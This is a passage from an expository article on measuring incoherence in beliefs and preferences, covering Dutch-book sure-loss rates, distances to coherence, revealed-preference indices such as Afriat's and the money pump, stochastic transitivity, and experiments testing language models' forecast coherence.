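As the first two specialists' figures fall gradually towards 50 per cent each, the third statement belongs to no minimal conflict. The second requirement therefore makes the measure for all three statements equal the measure for the first two, which falls to zero. By the third requirement, the measure must then be zero for figures of 50, 50 and 80 per cent. Those figures are inconsistent, so a measure of zero violates the first requirement. De Bona keeps the first and third requirements and weakens the second. On the absolute measure, the original statements are 0.3 from consistency,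 and one of the smallest repairs changes each figure by 0.1, including the third specialist's.

### Why the two families agree

At (0.2, 0.2), the absolute distance is 0.6, which equals the sure loss divided by the largest stake. The largest-coordinate distance is 0.3, which equals the sure loss divided by the sum of the stakes. Both equalities hold for every set of credences over finitely many events.

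Let *c*ᵢ be the agent's credence in event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be the opponent's stake on that event, negative if the opponent bets against it. Let *T*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* occurs in possible world *j* and 0 if it does not. In world *j* the opponent gains the sum over *i* of *b*ᵢ(*T*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢ). The opponent wants stakes that make the gain in the worst world as large as possible:

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*T*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢ)

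An average of several numbers is never lower than the lowest of them. We can therefore replace the worst world with the worst probability distribution over worlds without changing the value. Each such distribution gives event *i* some probability *q*ᵢ, and the sets of *q*ᵢ that arise in this way are exactly the coherent credences. The opponent's problem becomes:

max over *b* of min over coherent *q* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)

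Here the opponent chooses stakes first, and an adversary then chooses the coherent credences *q* that hurt the opponent most. Choosing second is normally an advantage, but the duality theorem of linear programming (the maximisation of linear quantities under linear limits) shows that the order makes no difference here. So we can let the adversary choose *q* first, which makes the opponent's best reply easy to find.

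If the stakes may total at most 1, the opponent should bet everything on the event with the largest gap between *q*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ, and gains that gap. The adversary therefore picks the *q* whose largest gap is smallest, so the sure loss equals the largest-coordinate distance. Andrews and Sarkar use this version. If each stake may separately be at most 1, the opponent should bet the full amount on every event, in the right direction, and gains the sum of the gaps. The sure loss is then the absolute distance. De Bona and Finger (2015) used this result in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* to connect the two literatures. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, a 2026 paper on checking forecasts without knowing the outcomes, points out that if the caps differ between events, the gaps get different weights.

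The equivalence lets a standard computer routine find the worst Dutch book, and it lets the distances be read as amounts of money. It also guarantees, as the representation theorems did not, that an agent with nearly coherent beliefs bets almost like a coherent one. Suppose an agent's sure-loss rate by the sum of the stakes is 0.01. Then some coherent set of credences is within 0.01 of the agent's on every event in the list. The agent will buy or refuse a $1 ticket on any of these events just as an agent with those coherent credences would, unless the price is within a cent of its own credence. Even then, a mistake costs it at most a cent in expectation, calculated from the coherent credences.

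### Whether closer is better

A measure of distance from an ideal matters little if only reaching the ideal does any good. Jackson reports that Staffel thinks getting closer to coherence does help, much as half learning a language is useful, unlike coming second for a dream job. Credences guide action and represent the world, and Staffel argues that an agent can become better at both by moving closer to coherence.

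The Brier penalty measures how inaccurate an agent's credences are. It squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and adds up the squares. If the coin lands heads, the agent at (0.2, 0.2) gets (1 − 0.2)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.68, and it gets the same if the coin lands tails. At (0.5, 0.5) the penalty is 0.5 either way. The agent can therefore be sure that moving to (0.5, 0.5) would make it more accurate, without knowing anything about the coin.

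The penalty falls whichever outcome is true because the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the ends of the coherent line. An agent that moves straight towards the nearest point of the line gets closer to every point on it, including both ends. The guaranteed improvement of 0.18 equals the squared distance in the table. No other credences could guarantee a larger improvement, because no credences can have an average penalty below 0.5 across the two outcomes. Hess and Levine set out a general theorem by the mathematician Joel Predd and colleagues that covers every proper scoring rule, meaning a continuous penalty that an agent expects to minimise only by reporting its actual credence. Each such rule has a matching distance, and moving to the nearest coherent credences reduces the penalty by at least that distance whatever happens. The squared distance matches the Brier penalty, and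 the Kullback–Leibler distance matches a logarithmic one.

The agent benefits even if it moves only part of the way to coherence. If it raises both credences to 0.21, its Brier penalty falls to 0.6682 and its sure-loss rate, normalized by the sum of the stakes, falls from 0.3 to 0.29. At 0.22 the figures are 0.6568 and 0.28, and at 0.49 they are 0.5002 and 0.01. De Bona and Staffel proved that a path with both benefits exists in general, under certain conditions on the measure of accuracy. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) describes the strategy behind such results, which is to identify something valuable about full coherence and then look for a measure of distance from coherence such that reducing the distance brings steadily more of that value.

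This claim is about particular paths, and it doesn't imply that the less incoherent of any two agents is more accurate. For example, credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.2 in tails add up to 1.1, which is much closer to the coherent total of 1 than the 0.4 from credences of 0.2 in each. But if the coin lands tails, the first pair has a Brier penalty of 1.45, while the second has a penalty of 0.68.

### When the less exploitable agent chooses worse

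If the agent in the coin example knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, its credence in heads is exactly right and only its credence in tails needs correcting. Konek uses this version in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* to argue that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action.

Konek gives the agent a choice between two options. Option F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and option G pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Acting on its credence of 0.2 in heads, the agent expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 from F and 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6 from G, so it chooses G. Since 0.2 is the true chance of heads, 4.6 is also G's true expected payoff. If the agent moves its credences to (0.5, 0.5), it expects 3.5 from F and 2.5 from G, so it chooses F, whose true expected payoff is 3.8. The move makes the agent immune to Dutch books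 but lowers its true expected payoff by 0.8.

An incoherent agent's choice can depend on which of its credences it uses. If the agent at (0.2, 0.2) uses its credence in tails to infer that heads is 0.8 likely, it chooses F. The last two columns of the table give the true expected payoff from acting on each credence.

| Credences (heads, tails) | Sure-loss rate, by sum of stakes | Expected Brier penalty | Payoff acting on heads | Payoff acting on tails |
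|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.68 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| (0.35, 0.35) | 0.15 | 0.545 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.41 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.32 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The second and third rows are halfway to (0.5, 0.5) and halfway to (0.2, 0.8). An opponent can exploit the agent equally at either point, but the credences in the third row are better given the known chances. Only the move towards (0.5, 0.5) is guaranteed to improve accuracy, since the penalty at (0.2, 0.8) would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads. But an agent that knows the chances need not limit itself to guaranteed improvements. Konek quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who remarks that saying one freezing town is warmer than another in every season does not recommend its climate.

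Konek also gives a sharper example. Credences of 0.2 and 0.794 in the two outcomes of a coin toss are slightly incoherent, so an opponent can make a small guaranteed profit from them, but not from credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Yet in every choice between two options that depends on the coin, the incoherent pair leads to an expected payoff at least as high as the coherent pair does, and sometimes higher.

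Konek's repair is to measure practical value by how well credences guide choices. Suppose someone offers the agent a $1 ticket on heads at a price *t*, and the agent buys if its credence *x* is higher than *t*. If it refuses and the coin lands heads, it has missed a gain of 1 − *t*. If it buys and the coin lands tails, it has lost *t*. When every price from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its average shortfall is:

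- if heads: ∫ from *x* to 1 of (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *x*)²/2
- if tails: ∫ from 0 to *x* of *t* d*t* = *x*²/2

These are half the Brier penalties. If some prices are more likely than others, adding a weight *m*(*t*) inside the integrals gives other proper scoring rules. For example, the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which emphasises very low and very high prices, gives the logarithmic penalty. Measures of accuracy and of usefulness for action therefore have the same mathematical form.

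By this standard, the move from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) is an improvement on average. With equally likely prices, the total shortfall for the two credences falls from 0.34 to 0.25. The agent's credence in heads gets worse, which costs it 0.8 in the choice between F and G, but its credence in tails improves by more. Konek's example is therefore consistent with the claim that becoming more coherent can help an agent act well. But it shows that a reduction in the sure-loss rate doesn't measure how much the agent has gained, and can't be used to distinguish a good repair from a mediocre one.

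Konek can guarantee that some small move towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance only if the scoring rules for the two are similar enough. Let *m* and *n* be the rules' weight functions, and *x* and *y* the credences in a proposition and its negation. If *x* + *y* is more than 1, then *xy*/((1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)) must exceed both *r* and 1/*r*, where *r* is *m*(*x*)/*n*(*x*) divided by *m*(*y*)/*n*(*y*). At credences of 0.9 and 0.2, the Brier rule meets this condition when paired with either the logarithmic or the spherical rule. The logarithmic and spherical rules don't meet it when paired with each other, because the first quantity is 2.25 and the larger of *r* and 1/*r* is 2.35. In that case, no small move is certain to improve both scores. Konek admits to having no full defence of the similarity condition, and proves the result only for a single proposition and its negation.

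Staffel has a partial answer to the objection. The theory in *Unsettled Thoughts* is meant to evaluate credences, not to advise agents on how to change them, so it doesn't imply that the agent should move to (0.5, 0.5). Jackson finds this restriction disappointing in a theory for imperfect thinkers. Staffel also considers measuring the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy every requirement of rationality. If one of these requirements is to match known chances, the only acceptable credences for this coin are (0.2, 0.8), and the problem about direction disappears.

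### Reasoning from incoherent credences

An agent that can't repair all its credences still has to form new ones and learn from evidence. The measures show that these new inferences need not add to its incoherence. If each one did, a small initial flaw could grow until the agent's beliefs were useless.

Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 0.2 chance of winning, 0.3 of drawing and 0.3 of losing. An opponent can buy $1 tickets on all three results for 80 cents and collect $1, a profit of 0.25 on the money put in. The forecaster must also state a credence in a draw given that the team doesn't win, and accept bets at that price that are cancelled if the team wins. A result of Schervish and colleagues implies that any answer between 0.375 and 0.625 leaves the opponent's best rate of profit at 0.25. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, which is inside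 that range. They show that the formula's answer always falls within the corresponding range when the credences add up to less than 1, so an incoherent forecaster has a reason to use the same formula as a coherent one.

De Bona and Staffel extend the idea to learning. They imagine Jane and Clara, who each have credence 0.4 that A and B are both true, 0.4 that B is true without A, and 0.9 that B is true. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but don't. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A and 0.5 in its negation, and Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7. Both plans lead to coherent credences, but Jane's fits better with their earlier credences. De Bona and Staffel propose that an agent should plan its updates to add as little as possible to the loss an opponent could force by betting before and after the agent learns the evidence. For a coherent agent,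 this reduces to the standard rule for learning from evidence. They note, however, that Babic studied incoherent agents following a version of the standard rule and concluded that the results count against advising agents to approximate the ideal.

### How the choice of propositions affects the result

All these measures apply to a chosen list of propositions. If an observer asks the agent only about heads, the answer of 0.2 is coherent by itself, and the incoherence appears only when the observer also asks about tails. Adding propositions can raise a sure-loss rate but never lower it, because the opponent can ignore the new bets. A rate of zero therefore means only that the agent is coherent on the propositions tested. The medical example also shows that checking statements in pairs can miss a conflict.

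An agent's credence in an event can also depend on how the event is described. For example, it might have credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.3 that it will not land tails, which is the same event. An opponent could then buy a $1 bet on heads from the agent for 20 cents, sell it a $1 bet on "not tails" for 30 cents, and keep 10 cents however the coin lands. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language models can learn from evidence as probability theory requires, treats consistency across descriptions as the most basic check, because the laws of probability apply to events and can't constrain numbers attached to descriptions. An observer who allows only one credence per event can't detect this kind of incoherence. Also, when the agent is a language model, the observer measures the probabilities stated in its answers, which may or may not correspond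 to anything that should be called a belief.

Coherence does not make credences reasonable either. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent has coherent credences about any set of events. Konek makes the same point with conspiracy theorists, who may be as safe from Dutch books as the best forecasters. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models to reduce their sure losses. A model could fully satisfy that objective by becoming certain of a single false story about the world, so the training would also have to reward accuracy.

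## Measures of incoherence in preferences and choices

Economists and psychologists use different kinds of data to measure how inconsistent preferences are. Economists mostly use purchase records, because prices show what else the buyer could have afforded and how much money was at stake. Psychologists more often offer people the same pairs of options many times, so they have to account for people whose choices vary between repetitions. Researchers now apply both approaches to language models.

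### Two inconsistent purchases

Suppose a purchasing program spends $10 a week on fruit. The figures come from Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), with the quantities multiplied by ten.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Price of a pear | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Purchase | 4 apples and 8 pears, for $10 | 10 apples, for $10 |
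| Cost of the other week's purchase | $5 | $8 |

In week 1 the program bought the mixture when ten apples would have cost only $5, which reveals a preference for the mixture. In week 2 it bought ten apples when it could have had the mixture and $2 worth of extra fruit. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. They violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference. This axiom forbids any cycle of bundles in which the agent bought each one when it could have afforded the next, and at least once the next bundle was strictly cheaper than the one it bought. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function that increases with quantity explains all of them.

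Afriat later proposed grading violations by how far the budgets must shrink before the cycle disappears. An alternative counts as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The critical cost efficiency index is the highest *e* below which no cycle remains, and consistent purchases score 1. In the example, ten apples stay affordable in week 1 until the budget falls below $5, and the mixture stays affordable in week 2 until the budget falls below $8. The week 2 link breaks first as the budgets shrink, and this ends the cycle, so the index is 0.8.

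*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, introduced the money pump index, which adds up the possible profit from every link in a cycle of inconsistent choices. A trader who knew the program's plans could buy the ten apples in week 1 for $5 and the mixture in week 2 for $8, and sell both bundles to the program for a total of $20. The profit of $7 is 35 per cent of the program's spending, so the index is 0.35. The trader would have to borrow fruit to deliver the mixture on time, but Echenique and colleagues use the trader only to put a price on the inconsistency.

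The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the purchases that some utility function can explain. Removing either purchase leaves a consistent record, so here it is 0.5. (Some economists report the number of purchases removed, which is 1.)

These indices can rank the consistency of two agents differently. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes a consumer who buys one unit of one good and two of another when they cost $1 and $2, then reverses the quantities when the prices reverse. The consumer spends $5 each time, and the other bundle would have cost $4. Afriat's index is again 0.8 and the Houtman–Maks index is again 0.5, but the money pump index is only 0.2. Afriat's index depends on the weakest link in the cycle, which is equally weak in both examples. The Houtman–Maks index doesn't depend on the sums of money. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks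 Index* (He and Hu, 2026) proves that whether a record is consistent depends only on which alternatives were cheaper, more expensive or equal in price, so a cycle worth a tenth of a cent counts as much as one worth $7.

Read carefully, an index of 0.8 means that, whichever utility function we attribute to the program, in at least one week it could have done as well for almost 20 per cent less. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index along these lines. Economists often say instead that an agent with this index wastes 20 per cent of its income. Echenique objects that waste requires some level of well-being that the agent could have reached more cheaply, and no utility function fits the program's choices. If the program aimed only to get the same two bundles, it could have saved 35 per cent.

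Neither Afriat's index nor the money pump index is designed to measure how often an agent departs from its usual preferences. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each have the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Both score 0.8 on Afriat's index, and the money pump between any two conflicting purchases is 0.3 for both. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them, because Alice's record becomes consistent after removing one purchase in ten, while Bob's requires removing five in ten. The difference is large if we want to predict what each will pursue.

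A longer record can contain many overlapping cycles. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form three cycles, with indices of 0.250, 0.125 and 0.200 and a mean of 0.192. The first two purchases alone form only the cycle with index 0.250, so the third purchase makes the agent look more consistent even though it creates two more violations. Lanier and colleagues avoid this by calculating the total a trader could extract from the whole record, which rises from $5 to $7 in Kader's example. Their measure is also easier to compute than a mean over all cycles, since 26 purchases already allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Kader estimates the mean by sampling.

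Echenique and colleagues studied two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 violated the axiom. But the typical money pump was worth about 6 per cent of food spending, and they could not rule out that small errors in the recorded prices made consistent households look inconsistent.

### Choices that vary from trial to trial

People may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Language models may too, because they normally sample their words from a probability distribution. The data are then choice probabilities, where P(A, B) is the probability that the agent chooses A over B.

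The simplest measure is the probability that a random triple of options forms a cycle. According to *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026), the statisticians Kendall and Smith proposed counting such cycles, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use their frequency to grade language models. If we sample one independent choice for each pair, the probability of a cycle is:

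P(A, B) × P(B, C) × P(C, A) + P(B, A) × P(C, B) × P(A, C)

An agent that tosses a fair coin for every choice scores 1/8 + 1/8, or 25 per cent, so the benchmark for having no preferences is 25 per cent rather than 100.

Random utility models explain varying choices by giving each option a fixed score and adding noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, options with scores *s*(A) and *s*(B) have

P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

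In the Thurstone model, the agent's valuation of each option varies along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the agent picks whichever option it currently values more. If the valuations are independent,

P(A, B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Suppose A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. The agent chooses A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and A over C with probability 0.88. If each pair is sampled once, the choices form a cycle 12.7 per cent of the time. Such a cycle is not evidence of inconsistent preferences, because the scores never change and rank the options consistently.

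The cycle rate can also change without any change in the scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when a language model answers with a single token, a unit of text such as a word, its choice follows a random utility model exactly. The model's internal scores for the possible tokens serve as its utilities, and a setting called temperature determines the amount of noise. For two options, the formula divides the gap between the scores by the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 would reduce the cycle rate in the example from 12.7 per cent to 0.06 per cent. The result applies to one prompt at a time, but a different wording or order may produce different scores.

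A more demanding test uses the choice probabilities themselves. Suppose the agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C), the probability of choosing A over C, to be at least as high as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). The moderate version requires it to be at least as high as the smaller of the two, and the weak version only requires it to be at least 0.5.

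| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.85 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | violated | violated | satisfied |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | violated | violated | violated |

Only the agent in the last row has a cycle in its usual choices. Every Bradley–Terry agent satisfies the strong condition, because the gap between the scores of A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) measure how far P(A, C) falls short of the strong condition on average, and compare the result with that for simulated agents that have one ordering and random noise. In the third row, the shortfall is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

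A shortfall larger than the simulations produce rules out a single ordering only if the noise is the same for every option. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits language models with a Thurstone model that gives each option its own variance. If A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, then P(A, B) is 0.84, P(B, C) is 0.57 and P(A, C) is 0.69. These probabilities violate strong stochastic transitivity because the agent is much less sure how good C is, even though the means are fixed and put the options in a single order.

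### Inconsistency that a good fit can hide

Fitting a utility function can fail to reveal an inconsistency. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) split an agent's preferences into a part that follows from scores and a part that runs in a cycle. They note that the cyclic part produces intransitive choices only if it is large enough to dominate the score-based part.

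In the Bradley–Terry example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give gaps of 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. Adding a cyclic preference of strength 1 for A over B, B over C, and C over A changes the gaps to 2, 2 and 1, and the probabilities to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.73. No set of scores produces these gaps, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are still exactly 2, 1 and 0, and they correctly predict which option the agent usually chooses in every pair. The cycle rate doesn't reliably detect the cyclic preference either. It is 22 per cent for this agent, but halving the temperature lowers it to 11.5 per cent, less than the 12.7 per cent for the agent without the cyclic preference.

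Averaging over many runs can also hide a change of preferences. Suppose a model ranks the options A, B, C in half its runs and C, B, A in the other half. Each option then beats each of the others half the time. Giving all three options equal scores fits these data perfectly and suggests that the model is indifferent, although it has a definite ranking in every run. Averaging can also create a cycle that isn't present in any run, just as majority voting gave the company board cyclic preferences. Chawla and colleagues find that a mixture of several rankings often predicts language models' choices better than one ranking does. A model that kept the same ranking throughout a task could be coherent during that task, but a test that pooled its runs would miss this.

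A consistent ranking also does not imply consistent strengths of preference. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another. When asked to compare the flights directly, it answers that the traveller would be indifferent if the better one cost $40 more. The same flight ranks higher both times, but the prices imply a $100 difference in value and the direct comparison implies $40. The best single pair of values is $280 and $220, which misses each of the three answers by $20.

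Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, use comparisons of this kind to separate noise from inconsistency. They treat each answer as the sum of the value implied by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy, and random noise. Repeating the question and averaging the answers reduces the noise but not the discrepancy. In the flight example, if $300, $200 and $40 are the long-run averages, the $20 errors will remain however many times someone asks. They also note that gross violations of transitivity are rare in people once researchers model the noise in their answers, so a raw count of cycles may exaggerate how inconsistent people are too.

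### Indifference, random choice and list order

Exact ties in cost cause problems for all the purchase indices. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example in which a consumer spends $12 on one bundle when a second would have cost $9, and later spends $12 on the second when the first would also have cost $12. This violates the axiom, but shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the tie, so Afriat's index gives a perfect 1. The money pump index is 3/24, or 0.125, and the Houtman–Maks index is 0.5. If the first bundle had been very slightly different and cost just over $12 on the second occasion, there would be no violation, and the money pump index would jump to 0 and the Houtman–Maks index to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that, if any continuous and increasing utility function is allowed, no index can both change smoothly with the data and give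 a perfect score only to consistent purchases.

Ties affect paired choices differently. If an agent is indifferent among three options and settles each choice with a fair coin, 25 per cent of sampled triples form cycles. Asking each question 101 times and taking the majority answer doesn't lower that rate, because the majority is equally likely to favour either option. Statistical tests for genuine cycles must therefore handle probabilities of exactly 1/2, which earlier theory excluded, according to *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026). A Bradley–Terry model represents this indifference well by giving the options equal scores. But it gives the same scores to an agent that ignores the options and answers at random, and it fits that agent's behaviour perfectly.

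An agent that spends at random can easily look consistent if it makes only a few purchases. At the two sets of fruit prices above, the program violates the axiom only if it spends less than a third of its money on apples in week 1 and more than two-thirds on apples in week 2. If it divides each $10 at random, with every split equally likely, this happens one time in nine. Otherwise, Afriat's index and the Houtman–Maks index are 1 and the money pump index is 0. Even with five purchases at each set of prices, random spending satisfies the axiom about a quarter of the time. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with what random spending would score on the same budgets.

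Small samples can make a consistent agent look inconsistent when the measure depends on choice probabilities. If an agent chooses A with probability 0.5, its observed rate over ten trials will be at least 0.6 or at most 0.4 in about three samples out of four. Errors of this size produce many apparent violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The comparison with simulated agents in Chawla and colleagues is meant to account for these errors.

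A bias toward the first option listed can make an agent look either perfectly coherent or completely random. Suppose an agent always picks whichever option comes first. If the experimenter always lists A before B and both before C, the agent's choices form a perfect ranking with no cycles. If the experimenter shuffles the order for each question, 25 per cent of triples form cycles. Wang and colleagues shuffle the order and add a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the advantage of coming first, which lets them estimate the options' scores separately from the bias. They calculate the cycle rate directly from the choices, so this correction does not remove the bias from it.

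Purchase data have the same weakness. A program that spends everything on the first good listed satisfies the axiom as long as the list stays in the same order, because its choices match those of an agent that wants only that good. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) tests Afriat's index against random answers partly because several models chose "Option 1" throughout.

### Tests that need no correct answers

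In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using representation theorems to test and train AI systems. Andrews generates artificial choice problems with a known logical structure, collects the model's responses, and calculates how far they are from satisfying a set of axioms. Most evaluations instead compare a model's answers with correct ones or with human judgements. Andrews relies on results that apply to finite lists of answers, because the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage concern preferences over every conceivable option. If the answers satisfy the axioms, some objective explains all of them, so no further test of the same answers can show that they violate that standard of rationality.

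The proposal has three penalties. The penalty for beliefs is the sure-loss rate, measured against the sum of the stakes. The penalty for purchases is 1 minus Afriat's index. Andrews prefers this penalty to the money pump index for training because it changes smoothly with the model's choices. Andrews also shows that drawing prices at random eliminates the problem of ties if the model spends its whole budget and chooses at each set of prices independently of the others.

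Andrews's remaining penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose that in each of two rounds, a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it does not. The forecast is the same in both rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a rain ticket | 60 cents | 30 cents |
| Price of a dry ticket | 30 cents | 60 cents |
| Rain tickets bought | 20 | 1 |
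| Dry tickets bought | 10 | 2 |
| Total spent | $15.00 | $1.50 |

In round 1 the model bought more rain tickets even though they cost twice as much. An expected-utility maximiser that does not enjoy risk would do this only if it thought rain at least twice as likely as a dry day. By the same reasoning, its choice in round 2 would require it to think a dry day at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief fits both rounds. But the purchases satisfy the generalized axiom, because $1.50 was not enough to buy the tickets from round 1. If the model also says that rain and a dry day each have probability 0.5, its stated credences are coherent.

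Andrews's joint penalty detects the conflict. It relies on a theorem by Echenique and Saito about when one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain a series of investments. The calculation multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a factor *E* and lowers *E* until the contradiction disappears. Here the model held twice as many of one ticket as the other in both rounds, so *E* is 0.5 and the penalty, 1 − *E*, is also 0.5.

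To apply these tests to a language model, the experimenter has to decide what counts as one agent. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, in each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Within a role, inconsistencies between different wordings of the same problem count as violations. The experimenter also has to choose the axioms. Using full expected utility theory means penalising a model for preferring known odds to unknown ones, which some people would consider sensible caution. Since coherence doesn't guarantee a good objective, Andrews presents the penalties for incoherence as an addition to other training signals.

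### Why the scores do not add up

The sure-loss rate for beliefs and the money pump for preferences have the same structure, in that the agent's greatest exposure to exploitation equals its smallest departure from some coherent agent. Lanier and colleagues prove this for purchases, in parallel with the result linking sure-loss rates to distances. They show that the most a trader could extract by rearranging the whole purchase record equals the least the consumer overpaid for what it got, under the utility function most favourable to the consumer.

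The result for purchases uses a stricter standard than the generalized axiom, because it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the consumer on every occasion. Someone who buys 10 kilos of rice at $10 a kilo, and later 2 kilos at $5, satisfies the axiom. They could still have saved $40 by buying 2 kilos at $10 and 10 kilos at $5, so their total money pump is $40. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether they could have stored the rice and whether they needed it equally both times.

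Adding a belief score to a preference score would require deciding how much weight to give each. A sure-loss rate of 0.1 means an opponent who chooses the bets can guarantee a profit of 10 cents per dollar staked. A money pump index of 0.1 means a trader could have kept 10 per cent of what the agent spent, at prices set by the market or an experimenter. Neither figure indicates how many bets or purchases the agent will make. Suppose one agent scores 0.02 for beliefs and 0.10 for preferences, while another scores 0.06 and 0.04. The second agent has the lower total if the two scores count equally, but the first has the lower total if errors in belief count double.

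Even with an agreed exchange rate, the total would miss conflicts between beliefs and preferences. The model that bought the weather tickets has a sure-loss rate of 0 for its stated credences and a perfect Afriat index for its purchases. Its total would be 0, the same as a fully coherent agent's, even though its two investments imply opposite beliefs about the weather.

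## Experiments on the consistency of model forecasts

Researchers can calculate a sure-loss rate before anyone knows which events will happen. Getting probabilities from a language model also costs little, so researchers can test it on thousands of related questions.

### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models and requested 365,100 probabilities. They used 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a trading date between August and December 2025. For each request, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name, and asked for the probability of some event on the next trading day.

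The events came from four bins: returns below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These bins and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model answered each question in a separate session, where it couldn't see the other questions or its answers to them, much as a chatbot answers questions from different users. A linear program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake.

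In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave these probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, so the third is 0.0334 too high. An opponent can guarantee a profit of 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011 per unit staked, by betting a third of the stake on each of the narrow ranges and a third against the wide one. The three probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, which suggests that the model counted days in the 60-day history and miscounted.

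The most coherent of the fifteen models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, with a mean sure-loss rate of 0.002, and the least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199. The rate equals the distance from a model's answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one probability. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were therefore within about 0.2 percentage points of a coherent set on average, and Mistral's within about 20. For comparison, a model that gives a 70 per cent chance both to an event and to its opposite has a rate of 0.2. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of a rate.

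The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their mean Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, a spread of about 10 per cent, while their sure-loss rates differed by a factor of nearly 100. The difference in coherence was statistically clear for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and the difference in accuracy for only 32. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

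The linear program uses only the logic of the events, so an opponent can be a far worse forecaster than the model and still find the Dutch book. Yudkowsky's point that people won't spot a far more capable machine's mistakes therefore doesn't apply here. The method also works on questions that nobody can grade yet. When asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B had rates of 0.007 to 0.008, three to four times its rate for the next day.

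### How the questions change the answers

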